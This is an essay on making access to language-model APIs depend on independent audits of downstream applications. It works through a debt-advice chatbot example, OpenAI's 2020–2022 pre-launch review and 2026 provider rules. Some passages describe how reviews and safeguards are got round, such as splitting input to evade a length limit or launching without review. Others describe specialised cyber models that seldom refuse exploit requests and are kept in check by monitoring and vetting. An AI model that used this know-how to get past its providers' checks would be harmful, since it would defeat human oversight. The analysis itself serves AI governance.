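# Making access to language models conditional on application audits

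## What an audit condition is and where the idea comes from

An audit condition is a contract term that lets a customer get or keep access to a large language model only if an independent party audits what the customer has built. A large language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that produces text in response to text. Most companies that put one into a product do not train it. Instead, their software sends requests to a model on someone else's servers through an application programming interface (API), and the audit condition is part of the contract for that access. *Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) recommends such a condition to the companies that run the models. OpenAI had already tried a weaker measure, reviewing each application itself, from 2020 to 2022.

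### The chain from model to user

Suppose a small British company offers a chatbot to people who have fallen behind on their bills. The company did not train the underlying model and has no copy of it. Another company, the provider, runs the model and grants access to it. The small company is the downstream developer, and the chatbot is its application. Besides the model, the application includes the instructions the developer sends with every message, a budget calculator, pages on insolvency and benefits, and a safeguard meant to pass a distressed person to a human adviser. A person who asks the chatbot about unpaid council tax is an end user, who usually has no contract with the provider and may never have heard of it.

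Often an intermediary stands between the provider and the developer, such as a cloud platform, a reseller or a routing service that sends each request to one of several models. The provider then has no direct contract with the developer. To place a duty on the developer, it needs a flow-down term, a clause that obliges the intermediary to impose the same duty on its own customers. Some intermediaries have no official standing. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) deals with "shadow APIs", unverified endpoints that third parties present as access to official models. A developer who bought access through one would have signed no agreement that links it to the provider, even indirectly, and might not be using the model it thinks it is.

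The company is invented, but debt advice is a regulated field in the UK. Credit Connect's *Generative AI with human oversight could transform debt advice sector* (2026) reports on a study of the field by the Money Advice Liaison Group and the AI firm Wyser. In their view, self-serve AI needs robust safeguards because so many clients are vulnerable and public trust is so low.

### Structured access

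A provider can set conditions on access because the model stays on the provider's servers. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gave this kind of arrangement its name. People use an AI system through a controlled interface and never receive enough information to alter or rebuild it. Shevlane compares this access to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

Shevlane sorts the controls by what they are for. Use controls govern who may use the system, for what purpose and how. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from escaping the use controls by changing the system or making another like it. Use controls are fragile without these, because a developer who has a copy of the model can retrain it to remove restrictions the provider built in.

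A provider can control how its model is used through the software or through the procedure for getting access. For example, a provider that wants nobody to use its model for medical diagnosis could remove medical texts from the training data, which is a software-level control. It could also vet its customers and reject anyone who plans to diagnose patients, which is a procedural control. An audit condition is a procedural control that leaves the model unchanged but changes what a developer must do to use it.

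A provider that hosts the model itself can monitor requests, block a customer who breaks the rules, change the rules, and withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful. Once it has handed over the model as a file, it cannot take the file back, and the recipient can pass it on. Shevlane mentions expiring licence keys for software on the customer's own machine, but he expects them to be less secure than the hosted equivalent, and the provider still couldn't directly see what the customer does. An audit condition is therefore hard to enforce for open-weight models, whose parameters developers can download and run without the provider. The publisher of such a model could write an audit duty into the licence, but it could not cut off a developer who ignored it.

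Shevlane's account already includes downstream developers. He reports that OpenAI's documentation for its GPT-3 models suggested that a chatbot confined to mathematics would probably be acceptable, but that OpenAI wanted to stop developers from building an open-ended one. The developer could keep the chatbot narrow by inserting each question into a template with a few sample answers, one of them a polite refusal to discuss politics. OpenAI could in theory notice from the incoming prompts if the developer later loosened the template. A provider could likewise notice if a debt-advice chatbot began to recommend loans. But the provider sees only what passes through the API, so it cannot tell whether a human adviser picks up when the chatbot hands over a distressed user.

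Shevlane answers the objection that structured access concentrates power among AI developers, but he deliberately leaves out the law. He treats licences that specify how someone may use a model as a separate, legal method that could work alongside the technical and procedural ones. An audit condition needs both kinds of method. The contract obliges the application developer to undergo an audit, and control of the servers lets the provider act on a refusal without first going to court.

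### Three layers of audit

Access controls determine who may use a model, but checking whether the resulting product is sound takes an audit. Mökander and colleagues define an audit as a systematic and independent process of gathering evidence about an organisation or a system, evaluating it and reporting the result to the people concerned. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the leading AI companies, defines three related terms. Evaluation measures or analyses the properties of a system or of the organisation behind it, verification confirms whether a particular claim is true, and assessment covers either or both, however informal. A benchmark score for the debt-advice chatbot would be an evaluation, but far less than an audit.

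Mökander and colleagues propose audits at three layers:

- A governance audit examines the provider as an organisation: its procedures, its lines of accountability and its quality management.
- A model audit examines the capabilities and limits of the model after its initial training and before anyone adapts it to a particular product.
- An application audit examines a product built on the model, asking whether its purpose is lawful and what it does to the people who use it.

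Each layer of auditing produces information that the others can use. In the debt-advice case, the governance audit would make the provider state its intended and disallowed uses, so that an application auditor could check debt advice against them. If the model audit recorded that the model makes errors in arithmetic, the application auditor would look for evidence that the developer had allowed for this, perhaps by leaving all sums to the budget calculator. Logs from the application would go back to the provider, which should use them when it redesigns the model.

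The argument for auditing at the application layer is that some harms depend on context. What counts as unjust discrimination varies between jurisdictions, and an expression acceptable in one setting may be offensive in another, so an auditor who examines only the model can say little about either. Accuracy can also depend on context. Mökander and colleagues warn that a model that scores well on TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions across 38 domains, may still be untruthful in a specialised field.

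Debt advice poses a harder problem, because an answer can be accurate but wrong for the person asking. In an article by the Australian consumer group CHOICE, a National Debt Helpline worker gives the example of a caller who asks about a payday loan to buy food. It may be better to discuss emergency food relief with the caller, and he thinks a chatbot would miss that context. A correct explanation of payday loans would pass any truthfulness test that an auditor ran on the model alone.

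An experiment in a neighbouring field gives this some support. In *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services*, Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues (2025) listed risks specific to investment management and capital markets, then tested open-source guardrails, which filter a model's inputs and outputs, on data from deliberate attempts to provoke bad outputs. The guardrails missed most of the listed risks. The researchers also note that a general safety benchmark accepts specialised financial advice if it carries a disclaimer. They argue that this may be a reasonable baseline for the provider of a general-purpose model but may not fit the rules that bind a financial firm. They did not cover consumer finance, so their results apply to debt advice only by analogy.

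The underlying model needs auditing as well as the application. Mökander and colleagues call the choice between the two a false dichotomy, since some faults, such as those in the training data, are best dealt with upstream. *Frontier AI Auditing* concentrates on the companies that develop the most capable models and leaves out those that only build on them, partly because one improvement upstream benefits many products. It still calls for assessment of deployed systems in high-risk settings, and it warns that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if the underlying model or system has been audited too. If a provider requires its customers to be audited but isn't audited itself, their audits therefore give weaker assurance.

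### Two sentences of advice

Two sentences in the conclusion of the 2023 paper propose linking access to audits. They recommend that providers demand application audits of the products and services built on their models, and suggest that providers could do so through structured access, making permission to use the model conditional on such terms. Mökander and colleagues do not draft the terms, name an auditor, or specify when the audit is due or what happens to a developer who fails it. They describe five possible arrangements for who audits (private firms, a government agency, an industry body, non-profit organisations and an international organisation) and leave the choice open, although their next sentence urges like-minded providers to set up and fund an industry body that would conduct or commission audits.

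The advice also fits awkwardly with the rest of the paper. Earlier, the researchers recommend making governance and model audits obligatory for every provider but using application audits "more selectively". The conclusion omits this qualification. They also decide against governance audits of downstream developers, because so many scattered companies build on language models that the audits would be difficult to implement. That concern applies almost equally to auditing each company's product. The sensible reading is that the provider selects only some applications for audit, but the paper does not explain how it should choose them.

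A year later Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar (2024), in *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI*, restated the idea with a rough timetable. Providers would first submit to governance and model audits themselves, then make the use of their models conditional on application audits in the medium term, and establish the industry body in the long term. The paper concedes that a provider may lose some downstream applications this way, but cites a better brand and smaller legal and financial risks as compensating benefits. The order is a little odd, because the condition would take effect before the body that is supposed to conduct or commission the audits exists. The first providers to try it would have to use whatever auditors they could find.

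### What counts as an audit condition

An audit condition is a contract term under which a developer gets or keeps access to a model only if the developer's application undergoes an application audit, either before access begins or when the provider calls for one. An application audit is a systematic, independent examination of the application's purpose, legality, behaviour and effects. A well-drafted condition also requires remediation, which means the developer must correct the faults the auditor found by a set deadline and prove that it has done so. A term without this requirement is still an audit condition, but a developer could satisfy it without fixing even serious faults that the audit found.

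Several other practices resemble it or go by similar names.

| Practice | In the debt-advice case | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy: the provider's list of permitted, restricted and forbidden uses | The policy restricts financial advice | Nobody has to check whether the chatbot complies |
| Customer vetting | The provider checks who the company is and asks what it plans to build | Nobody examines the chatbot |
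| Provider review | The provider's staff try out the chatbot, or its software scans the traffic | The examiner is not independent |
| Certification | A certifier attests that the chatbot meets a published standard | Access to the model need not depend on the certificate |
| Access for outside researchers | A university team runs tests on the model | The team studies the provider's model, not the developer's application |

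Provider review is the easiest of these to confuse with an audit, because the provider and the developer are different companies. But the provider earns money from the chatbot's requests, checks the chatbot against rules it wrote itself, and could expose a fault in its own model with a harsh finding. Mökander and colleagues insist on external auditors mainly with self-auditing companies in mind, where the risk of collusion is higher and managers may ignore findings that threaten the business. A provider reviewing a paying customer has some of the same incentives.

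Unlike an audit, certification requires a standard fixed in advance and institutions that protect the integrity of the process. An auditor can also work from an open question, such as how a particular chatbot might hurt someone in debt. Mökander and colleagues accept that application audits may form the basis for certification. A provider could then accept a certificate as proof that an audit had happened, which would make certification one way to meet the condition.

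Suppose the provider sends the debt-advice company a long form about the chatbot's safeguards and testing, and grants access if the answers look satisfactory. Access is conditional, but only the developer has examined the chatbot, so this is a more detailed form of customer vetting. It would become an audit condition if the provider also required an independent auditor to examine the chatbot and check the answers against the evidence.

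Or suppose a housing charity wants the chatbot on its website and insists that the company first pay an outside firm to audit the chatbot. The audit is thorough, but the provider's contract doesn't mention audits, and the company would keep its access to the model whatever the firm found. Only the charity's business is conditional on the audit.

A less clear-cut case is a contract that lets the provider appoint an independent auditor at any time and cut off a developer who will not cooperate. The chatbot can launch without an audit and may never have one. The contract still sets an audit condition because the developer cannot refuse an audit and keep access, but the condition is weak. If the provider may send its own staff instead of an independent auditor, the contract only gives the provider a right to review the application itself.

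## How OpenAI reviewed applications from 2020 to 2022

From 2020 to 2022, OpenAI's own staff reviewed the applications that developers wanted to launch on its models. OpenAI had opened its API as a private beta in June 2020, and it admitted that it could not anticipate everything people would build with a general-purpose text interface. Its launch announcement, as updated that September, described a mandatory "production review" before any application could go live (OpenAI, 2020). No large model provider has come closer to making access conditional on an audit for all its developers, but the review lacked an audit's independence because OpenAI conducted it itself.

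### What developers had to submit

Reviewers considered whether OpenAI supported the proposed use, how open-ended the application was, how risky it was, how the developer planned to handle misuse, and who the end users were. The debt-advice chatbot's narrow topic would have helped it, but its distressed users would probably have made reviewers more cautious.

Developers had to request a review early in a product's life. In a forum thread started by a developer with the username Cents, an OpenAI staff member explained that the requirement applied to anyone who served the model's output to more than five people, even if those people were colleagues or beta testers. It also applied to developers who used the model only for search and generated no text. Another developer in the thread wanted to use GPT-3 to extract musicians' names from public comments, then have a server look up the names in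 a database and discard the model's text. The staff member replied that this still counted as going live because a live product relied on the output.

OpenAI took requests through an online form. Developers confirmed that they had read its use-case guidelines, described the application and estimated how many tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes) they would need. They gave the maximum length of an end user's input and of the model's output. They also listed their risk mitigations, such as rate limits, content filters, human checks or a notice that an AI had written the text. They linked to a video, with a limit of two minutes per feature, that showed the application handling several inputs, including at least one that was irrelevant or inappropriate. OpenAI aimed to approve the request, refuse it or ask for more information within two business days. It sometimes took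 longer, judging by the forum thread *Haven't received an email regarding the result*.

The video let reviewers see the product working, which customer vetting alone would not have done. But the developer chose the inputs and made the recording, and OpenAI told developers that a few illustrative prompts would be enough. A video of the debt-advice chatbot might show it declining to write a poem and passing a distressed person to an adviser, but reviewers could not tell from the video whether the chatbot explained insolvency in a way that suited people in different circumstances.

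OpenAI also did some testing itself. In *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021), OpenAI says it "red teamed" applications, meaning that testers attacked them to look for vulnerabilities, but it doesn't say how many or how thoroughly. By March 2021, more than 300 applications were using GPT-3 and tens of thousands of developers were building on the API, but OpenAI said that it still reviewed every application.

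### Why open-ended applications counted as riskier

OpenAI called an application open-ended if people could use it to easily generate large amounts of customisable text from arbitrary prompts. It considered such applications especially easy to misuse. Their end users had almost the same powers as a developer with direct access to the API, but OpenAI had approved only the developer. A spammer whom OpenAI had turned away could sign up for a general writing tool instead.

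OpenAI recommended constraints that limit what people can do with an application. A topic limit stops a debt-advice chatbot from writing political posts, a cap on length slows down anyone producing text in bulk, and a human in the loop can catch a bad output before it reaches anyone. OpenAI also suggested restricting who could use the application, filtering its outputs and monitoring its use.

The guidelines turned these ideas into rules for particular kinds of product. A developer in the thread *Confused with the use case guideline* quoted one under which OpenAI would sometimes approve summarisers that accepted no more than a paragraph of input (150 tokens) and used its filter to exclude unsafe content. Chatbots needed a clear business purpose or clear value to the user. In *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, a developer complained that a change in the rules had made a half-built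 chatbot unacceptable. The thread also contains the objection that a falsehood from a character in a game would do no harm, so OpenAI should judge a chatbot by its context. Another participant had asked an unfiltered general-knowledge chatbot whether certain racist words were racist, and it had answered no every time.

OpenAI withdrew the game designer Jason Rohrer's access to GPT-3 in 2021 after a dispute over his website, Project December. Visitors to the site could chat with GPT-3 characters or design their own, and one man used it to imitate his dead fiancée. According to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, when Rohrer asked for a larger quota, OpenAI told him that the product broke its guidelines in numerous ways and set three conditions: he would have to stop visitors from creating their own characters, filter out sensitive topics and monitor conversations for toxic language. NDTV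 reported that he refused to add the monitoring tool.

The Algorithmic Bridge writes that OpenAI had let Rohrer's project launch. But he had put it online with a borrowed beta-testing credential, so it may never have been reviewed. If so, the case shows that a developer can bypass any review that starts with a form by launching without filling it in.

### The misuse that OpenAI had not predicted

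OpenAI reported in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) that it had detected and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3. Its guidelines and detection systems had at first focused on the dangers it expected, such as misleading political content and malware. People also misused the model in ways OpenAI had not anticipated or had not expected to be so common, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

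OpenAI did not say how many of these actors had passed a review. Some may have been developers still experimenting, and others end users of approved applications. The number is therefore weak evidence of how well the reviewers did their job. Still, a reviewer who works from a form and a list of guidelines will mostly look for the risks that someone anticipated when writing them.

OpenAI also changed its mind about limiting the length of the model's outputs. It had set caps because earlier influence operations had used long misleading texts written by hand. It then ran a pilot study of long-form generation and found that the caps had little effect on policy violations. OpenAI came to believe that short posts amplifying misleading content could be the greater risk. Developers had been stating their output limits on the review form, and some had presumably shortened their outputs to get approval,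 which now appeared to have improved safety only slightly.

### How the review ended

OpenAI relaxed its control over who could experiment with the models before it relaxed the review. In November 2021 it ended the waitlist for the API, so that anyone in a supported country could sign up and start building, but it kept the review before launch (OpenAI, 2021). In March 2022 it reorganised the process as "App Review", with a simpler form, according to the changelog of its *Usage policies* (2026). That June, *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022), a joint statement by OpenAI and the rival providers Cohere and AI21 Labs, still recommended approval before production access as one way to enforce usage rules.

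On 25 October 2022 OpenAI began letting developers launch applications as soon as they had submitted a short description and a screen recording, without waiting for its decision. The applications had to comply with OpenAI's policies and send end-user IDs, which help a provider trace misuse to a particular person. In the forum thread *New Open AI App Review Process*, one participant recalled long delays under the old system and called the new one faster. Another was wary of spending months on a product and learning only after launch that they had misunderstood the rules, a risk the old review had reduced.

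OpenAI also dropped registration on 9 November, fifteen days after dropping the wait. In a notice that a developer quoted in *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*, OpenAI said that combining automated and manual monitoring would prevent misuse more effectively and with less friction. OpenAI's policy of November 2026 requires some intermediaries to get prior approval but exempts ordinary applications.

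The review ended in autumn 2022, and OpenAI explained its reasons more fully the following March, though press coverage can give the impression that the review lasted until 2023. On 1 March 2023, TechCrunch's *Addressing criticism, OpenAI will no longer use customer data* reported the removal of the review as a change still to come. But the spokesperson TechCrunch quoted used the past tense, and OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*, published the same day, listed the removal among changes already made over the previous six months, a period that includes both dates in the changelog.

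The spokesperson said that OpenAI had approved "the overwhelming majority of apps" and that its monitoring had improved significantly within a year. The spokesperson also said that under the old process OpenAI had approved an "app idea in concept", which suggests that reviewers mostly judged plans.

The claim about monitoring is plausible. Steven Adler joined OpenAI in December 2020 to manage its product safety processes. In the Cognitive Revolution podcast interview *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, he recalls that the company had no content policy at the time and a very inaccurate content filter. He later recalibrated the filter and worked on its replacements.

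OpenAI also had commercial reasons to drop the review. TechCrunch noted that an automated system would reduce the load on staff and let OpenAI admit more developers when it was under pressure to make a profit. Adler says that when a rival allowed some use without a particular safeguard, OpenAI considered this when deciding whether to do the same. His remark shows that competition affected OpenAI's safety rules, but not that it ended the review, because he was talking about permitted uses.

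### What a high approval rate can show

Reviewers can approve almost every application and still have a large effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers submit 1,000 applications and the provider approves 950. All 950 might have been the same without a review. Or 300 of the developers might have added a filter or narrowed the topic to pass, and another 200 people might have read the guidelines and given up before applying. The approval rate is 95% in both cases. The 50 refusals could also matter a great deal if they included the most dangerous products.

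There is some evidence that developers changed their products. In *Exploring GPT-3*, a handbook for developers, Tingiris (2021) checks a sample question-answering application against the guidelines and finds that it belongs to the class OpenAI called "almost-always approvable". He still considers modifications, including content filtering, to improve its chances. On OpenAI's forum, jkane asked what a good request looked like, in a thread titled *Successful Pre-launch Review Request examples?*. An OpenAI employee replied that the company tried to give feedback even when it turned a request down, so that the developer could amend the product. Some approved applications could therefore have been refused at first.

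Some of these changes may have been cosmetic. The developer who asked about the 150-token limit on summarisers concluded from a reply that splitting a 600-token passage across four requests might be acceptable. That would comply with the wording of the rule but let the end user summarise a text four times as long as the limit.

The guidelines also seem to have discouraged some developers. Tingiris advised his readers to study them before spending much time on an application. In *How to get a review of an app idea before it's built?*, a developer did not want to start building a chatbot if OpenAI would reject the whole concept. But discouraging developers is only a benefit if it stops harmful products, and a cautious developer might have abandoned a harmless one. All this evidence comes from one handbook and a few people who chose to post on a forum. It is a reason not to rely on the simple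 inference from the approval rate, but it cannot show how often the review improved an application.

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which rules on government requests for surveillance, has faced a similar suspicion. It approved 99% of wiretap applications, according to Texas Public Radio (2013). In its *October 11, 2013 letter to Ranking Member Grassley* (2013), the court replied that 24.4% of the matters submitted over three months had involved substantive changes. The government had also altered or withheld many applications before final submission, often after an indication that a judge would refuse them. But Texas Public Radio pointed out that the court's staff might meet the government two or three times a week, which critics could take as a sign that the two worked too closely together.

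To judge OpenAI's review, one would want at least the following data:

- The number of applications that OpenAI approved as submitted, approved after changes or refused, and the number that developers withdrew, with a description of the changes. This would measure how much the review reshaped products.
- The number of developers who planned an application but never submitted it, and their reasons. A survey could estimate how many the rules deterred and whether their ideas were harmful.
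- The rate of serious violations among reviewed and unreviewed applications of the same kind, under the same monitoring. This would show whether the review reduced harm.

Comparing violations before and after autumn 2022 would not be enough to show whether review reduced them. OpenAI was improving its monitoring, so it might have found more violations even if developers behaved no worse. The release of ChatGPT, three weeks after OpenAI ended registration, probably also attracted different developers and products. OpenAI could have run a fairer test by letting a random share of lower-risk applications launch without review, then inspecting the reviewed and unreviewed groups in the same way.

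OpenAI appears to have published none of these data. In March 2022 it said it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents that year. When it explained a year later why it had ended the review, it did not say how many applications it had received or refused.

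## What model providers require of developers in 2026

OpenAI's published terms do not require developers to have their applications independently audited. These terms include its usage policies, service terms, rules for apps in ChatGPT and instructions for joining its restricted cybersecurity programme. OpenAI vets some customers closely and reserves the right to test some products, but it makes the decisions itself. It may also agree written terms with a particular customer, which could include an audit. Anthropic, Microsoft and Google set their own conditions, so they may require audits even though OpenAI's published terms do not.

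### Ordinary applications

Suppose the debt-advice company launches its chatbot on OpenAI's API in December 2026. It must follow the usage policies that take effect on 20 November, but it doesn't have to show OpenAI the chatbot before launch. OpenAI forbids developers to build tools that give tailored advice requiring a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. It also forbids them to automate high-stakes actions without human review in sensitive areas, which include financial activities and credit.

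The company has to work out for itself what these rules require. Its chatbot passes distressed people to a human adviser, but everyone else may get an answer that no adviser has seen. OpenAI does not define "appropriate involvement" in the policies, or explain how the rule applies where a regulator authorises firms instead of individual advisers. An auditor could examine how often the chatbot gives tailored advice and whether an adviser is available in practice. Without an audit, the company's interpretation stands until OpenAI notices a problem or someone complains.

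OpenAI's rule on professional advice now covers developers more explicitly. In October 2025, it restricted the "provision" of such advice, with law and medicine as examples. The new wording covers "building or offering AI tools" that provide it, so a company selling a debt-advice chatbot can't easily argue that the rule applies only to ChatGPT users.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) also require developers to follow the API's technical documentation and to make sure that end users follow it. They give developers a financial reason to keep safeguards switched on. OpenAI promises to indemnify API customers (cover their losses) if someone claims that the model's output infringes intellectual property, unless the customer disabled or ignored the relevant filtering or safety features. This incentive concerns only intellectual property, so it gives the debt-advice company no reason to check whether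 its chatbot explains insolvency correctly.

OpenAI monitors use of its services after an application launches and can withdraw access from developers who break the rules. A developer who thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can appeal. The monitoring is a form of provider review, although OpenAI may never look at a particular application.

The policies could even hinder an audit. OpenAI prohibits "unsolicited safety testing" and attempts to circumvent its safeguards. An auditor of the debt-advice chatbot would want to run similar tests, such as trying to make it recommend a payday loan or ignore a threat of suicide. The policies permit model evaluation and benchmarking, but only in a passage about training other models, which does not specify whether a developer's invitation makes a test solicited. A provider that demanded audits would have to give auditors clear permission to run such tests.

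### Uses and services that need approval

OpenAI does require intermediaries to get prior review and approval. These are platforms or services that let third parties access its models directly, such as a routing service. Using a model to power an application's features does not by itself trigger the rule, so the debt-advice chatbot is exempt.

Some products are harder to classify. For example, the company might let housing charities create their own chatbots on its website, each with its own instructions and documents. This still looks like an ordinary application if the charities can change only the opening hours and the list of local advisers, but if they can write any instructions they like, they have something close to direct access to the model. The intermediary rule addresses only part of OpenAI's earlier worry about open-ended applications, because a general writing tool can be very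 open-ended without giving anyone direct access.

OpenAI's policies do not list what an intermediary must submit, and they do not require the intermediary to examine its customers' applications. OpenAI could impose that duty when it approves an intermediary, but a developer could not tell from the public rules whether it had.

OpenAI also requires approval for national security, intelligence and law enforcement uses. It added law enforcement after October 2025, when the wording mentioned only national security and intelligence. A police force that wanted to use a model to summarise witness statements would now need approval, even if it built the tool for its own officers. OpenAI also requires these customers to preserve human judgment and accountability over high-stakes decisions, including the use of force.

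For some other prohibited uses, OpenAI may grant an exception to a specific partner. It considers who the partner is, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's compliance commitments. It may require written terms, and the exception covers only the partner, use and conditions that OpenAI approved.

These factors go further than an identity check, because a reviewer assessing safeguards has to consider the application. But OpenAI does not disclose whether its staff test the safeguards or only read about them. A partner's commitment to comply is also weak evidence, because the partner makes it before anyone can see whether it will comply. Still, OpenAI could conveniently make an independent audit a condition of an exception, since it already considers each case separately and may already write terms for it. It could do this without requiring an audit of every developer.

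### Verifying the customer

Developers may have to verify their organisation before using certain models or features. *API Organization Verification* describes OpenAI's process, which may check the business, an individual's identity, or both. A business gives its legal name, address and official identifiers, and accurately describes its activities or intended use of OpenAI. OpenAI may compare these details with registration or tax records and screen the business for risk. An individual provides an original government identity document and sometimes a selfie.

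OpenAI has tightened its limits on reusing an identity. In 2025, Business Standard reported that one person's identity document could verify an organisation every 90 days. OpenAI now lets an individual verify only one account or organisation, and it may block access after repeated attempts. This makes it harder for someone OpenAI has banned to return under another company name.

OpenAI's staff cannot manually override a verification result, and the company gives no further details about individual decisions. Developers can retry or appeal only if their verification process offers that option. In the forum thread *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a developer blamed a locked verification on a language mismatch in the software that reads documents. The developer had the documents ready, but a reply confirmed that OpenAI did not support retries and that support staff could not reset the process.

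A developer that fails verification keeps its existing access, so a mistaken failure may only delay its use of newer models. The same procedure would be much harsher if audits were required for products already in use. If a mistaken audit result shut down the debt-advice chatbot, clients could lose the service in the middle of a case.

Verification vets the customer, so the debt-advice company could pass with a valid registration number and an honest account of its plans, even if its chatbot gives dangerous advice.

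### Apps submitted to ChatGPT

Developers can also offer apps inside ChatGPT, which sends requests to the developer's software. This reverses the usual arrangement, in which a website like the debt-advice company's sends requests to OpenAI's model. Under OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* (2025), app publishers are independent developers using OpenAI's platform, not its customers.

If the company submits its budget calculator as a ChatGPT app, it warrants that the calculator complies with the law and with OpenAI's rules, and it promises not to hide what the calculator does. OpenAI may review or test the app at any time. It may also refuse or remove the app for any reason, but the company can appeal a removal.

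OpenAI limits what can go wrong by banning some functions. Apps may not handle payment card data or health information protected under US law, and they may not transfer money. A reviewer therefore doesn't have to judge whether the calculator makes payments safely, only check that it doesn't make them. These rules are easy to check, but they don't address whether the calculator's budgets are any good.

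OpenAI has the right to test apps, but its service terms don't oblige it to review them. In those terms, it also warns users that it has not verified apps made by third parties. A listing in ChatGPT is therefore poor evidence that anyone has tested the app thoroughly. Any tests OpenAI does run are provider review, even if it hires contractors to do them.

OpenAI could therefore test the debt-advice company's calculator before ChatGPT users see it, while the company could launch its full chatbot on its own website without any review. Yet the chatbot is the riskier of the two, since it talks to people in distress about their legal options. OpenAI probably treats them differently because it offers ChatGPT apps to its own users and would take some of the blame for a bad one.

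### Restricted models for security and biology

OpenAI's strictest checks apply to Daybreak, its programme for people who need help with security work that its ordinary safeguards block. The programme has two main tiers. Daybreak Blue makes some general-purpose models less likely to refuse defensive tasks, such as analysing malware. Daybreak Red adds specialised models that can help write exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software.

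In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), OpenAI reports an internal test of how often its models would complete requests for advanced techniques such as bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised model, completed 95.0% of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general-purpose model it is built on, completed 1.5%, or 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. OpenAI can't rely on a model like GPT-5.6 Cyber to refuse an attacker's requests, so it relies more on controlling who uses the model. The controls it lists are identity verification, account security, monitoring, limits on approved uses and legal attestations.

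#### What applicants must show

An organisation applies by filling in a form. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, the verification company Persona checks the business, then OpenAI checks its eligibility and suitability. OpenAI may ask about the organisation's cybersecurity capabilities, its planned work and the account it will use. It weighs the risks, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Paying for the service or signing a commercial agreement doesn't guarantee approval.

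Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must have a paid plan, stronger account security and a physical security key, and must verify their identity. The key protects the account if someone steals the password, but the provider can't use it to judge the owner's intentions.

Persona, an outside company, checks that a business is what it claims to be. It doesn't examine the business's software or how its staff use the model, so its check does not amount to an audit.

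#### GPT-6 Cyber

In November 2026, OpenAI added a further approval requirement for GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra trained for vulnerability research. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that OpenAI rated the model's cyber capabilities "Critical", the highest level in its safety framework. Organisations already approved for Daybreak Red need separate approval to use the model, although OpenAI plans to extend access to all Red customers.

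Many of OpenAI's requirements at this stage are technical. Staff must log in through a single central system wherever their organisation uses Daybreak Red. By default, API requests to GPT-6 Cyber must come from network addresses that OpenAI has approved. If a customer uses Zero Data Retention, an option that restricts OpenAI's storage of their data, their API projects generally also need an arrangement called Private Safety Processing.

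OpenAI continues to monitor use after it grants access. International Business Times describes monitoring specific to cyber tasks and checks on whether the model's behaviour matches what the user is authorised to do. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), drawing on CyberScoop's reporting, adds that the model checks in with OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour. Such monitoring can reveal a customer who described a legitimate purpose and then did something else.

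OpenAI's onboarding instructions include a test to confirm that the customer has set up its access correctly. The customer asks the model for a working exploit of a known flaw, on the customer's own machine. A customer could pass even if its staff shared passwords or ignored the limits of their authority. OpenAI also tells customers to name a human reviewer before they start and to keep people involved in high-impact findings, but the customer chooses the reviewer. The instructions do not require customers to submit regular reports or an outside assessment of their controls.

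#### No end users, or a joint review

OpenAI prohibits Daybreak customers from reselling their special access, embedding it in a product or using it for customer-facing work. It takes the same approach in the life sciences. Its *Changelog* describes GPT-6 Rosalind, a model for biological research, as available only to approved organisations for internal research by authorised users. OpenAI avoids much of the problem that application audits are meant to address, because the public does not use the resulting applications.

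A company that wants to sell a security product built on these capabilities must instead go through OpenAI's *Daybreak Cyber partner program*. The company applies and, if its plans seem suitable, discusses them with OpenAI. It then builds and validates the product, including its safeguards and controls, with support from OpenAI's engineers before launch. Either the product must keep the model within a bounded workflow and return curated outputs, or the partner's trained staff must operate the model and give customers only the outcome.

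The partner programme comes closest to an application audit, because OpenAI's engineers help examine a particular product before its customers use it. But they are even less independent than the reviewers of 2020 to 2022, since they may be validating safeguards they helped build. The arrangement could still produce a better product, because the engineers know the model well and can fix the faults they find.

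OpenAI can maintain its checks when another company supplies the model. Customers who use Daybreak through Amazon's Bedrock cloud platform still need OpenAI's approval. A provider could enforce an audit condition the same way, by refusing to activate a model on a cloud platform until it had seen the auditor's report.

Some users complain that access is unreliable. In the forum thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, one person describes receiving a welcome email for Daybreak Blue and losing access a day later without an explanation, and another reports the same problem. We can't tell from these posts how common the problem is or whether OpenAI had a good reason, but they do show that a clear explanation matters to people who have begun to rely on access.

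### Anthropic, Microsoft and Google

Anthropic also tightened its rules for sensitive uses in a usage policy revision announced in August 2025. *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, an analysis by the law firm Baker Donelson, compares this revision with OpenAI's later rule on professional advice and finds that both companies emphasised human oversight and clear safeguards in fields such as law, health care, finance and insurance. Requiring human oversight could make the debt-advice chatbot safer, but the requirement is part of a usage policy and does not make access depend on an audit.

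Anthropic runs a programme called Glasswing for security work. International Business Times describes it as giving vetted users access to capabilities that Anthropic's public models might block. It is unclear from this description what Anthropic asks applicants to prove or whether it examines the systems they build.

The same distinctions apply to Microsoft's registration for limited-access services and to Google's API terms. Anyone comparing the two companies with OpenAI should check whether their current contracts, including any terms specific to a model or service, require developers to accept an independent examination.

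### OpenAI's checks compared

The table sets out OpenAI's requirements by the route a developer takes. A single company may have to meet several of them.

| Route | What OpenAI checks | When | Evidence | Appeal | Kind of check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API application | Compliance with the usage policies | After launch | Monitoring and reports of misuse | Yes, against enforcement mistakes | Provider review |
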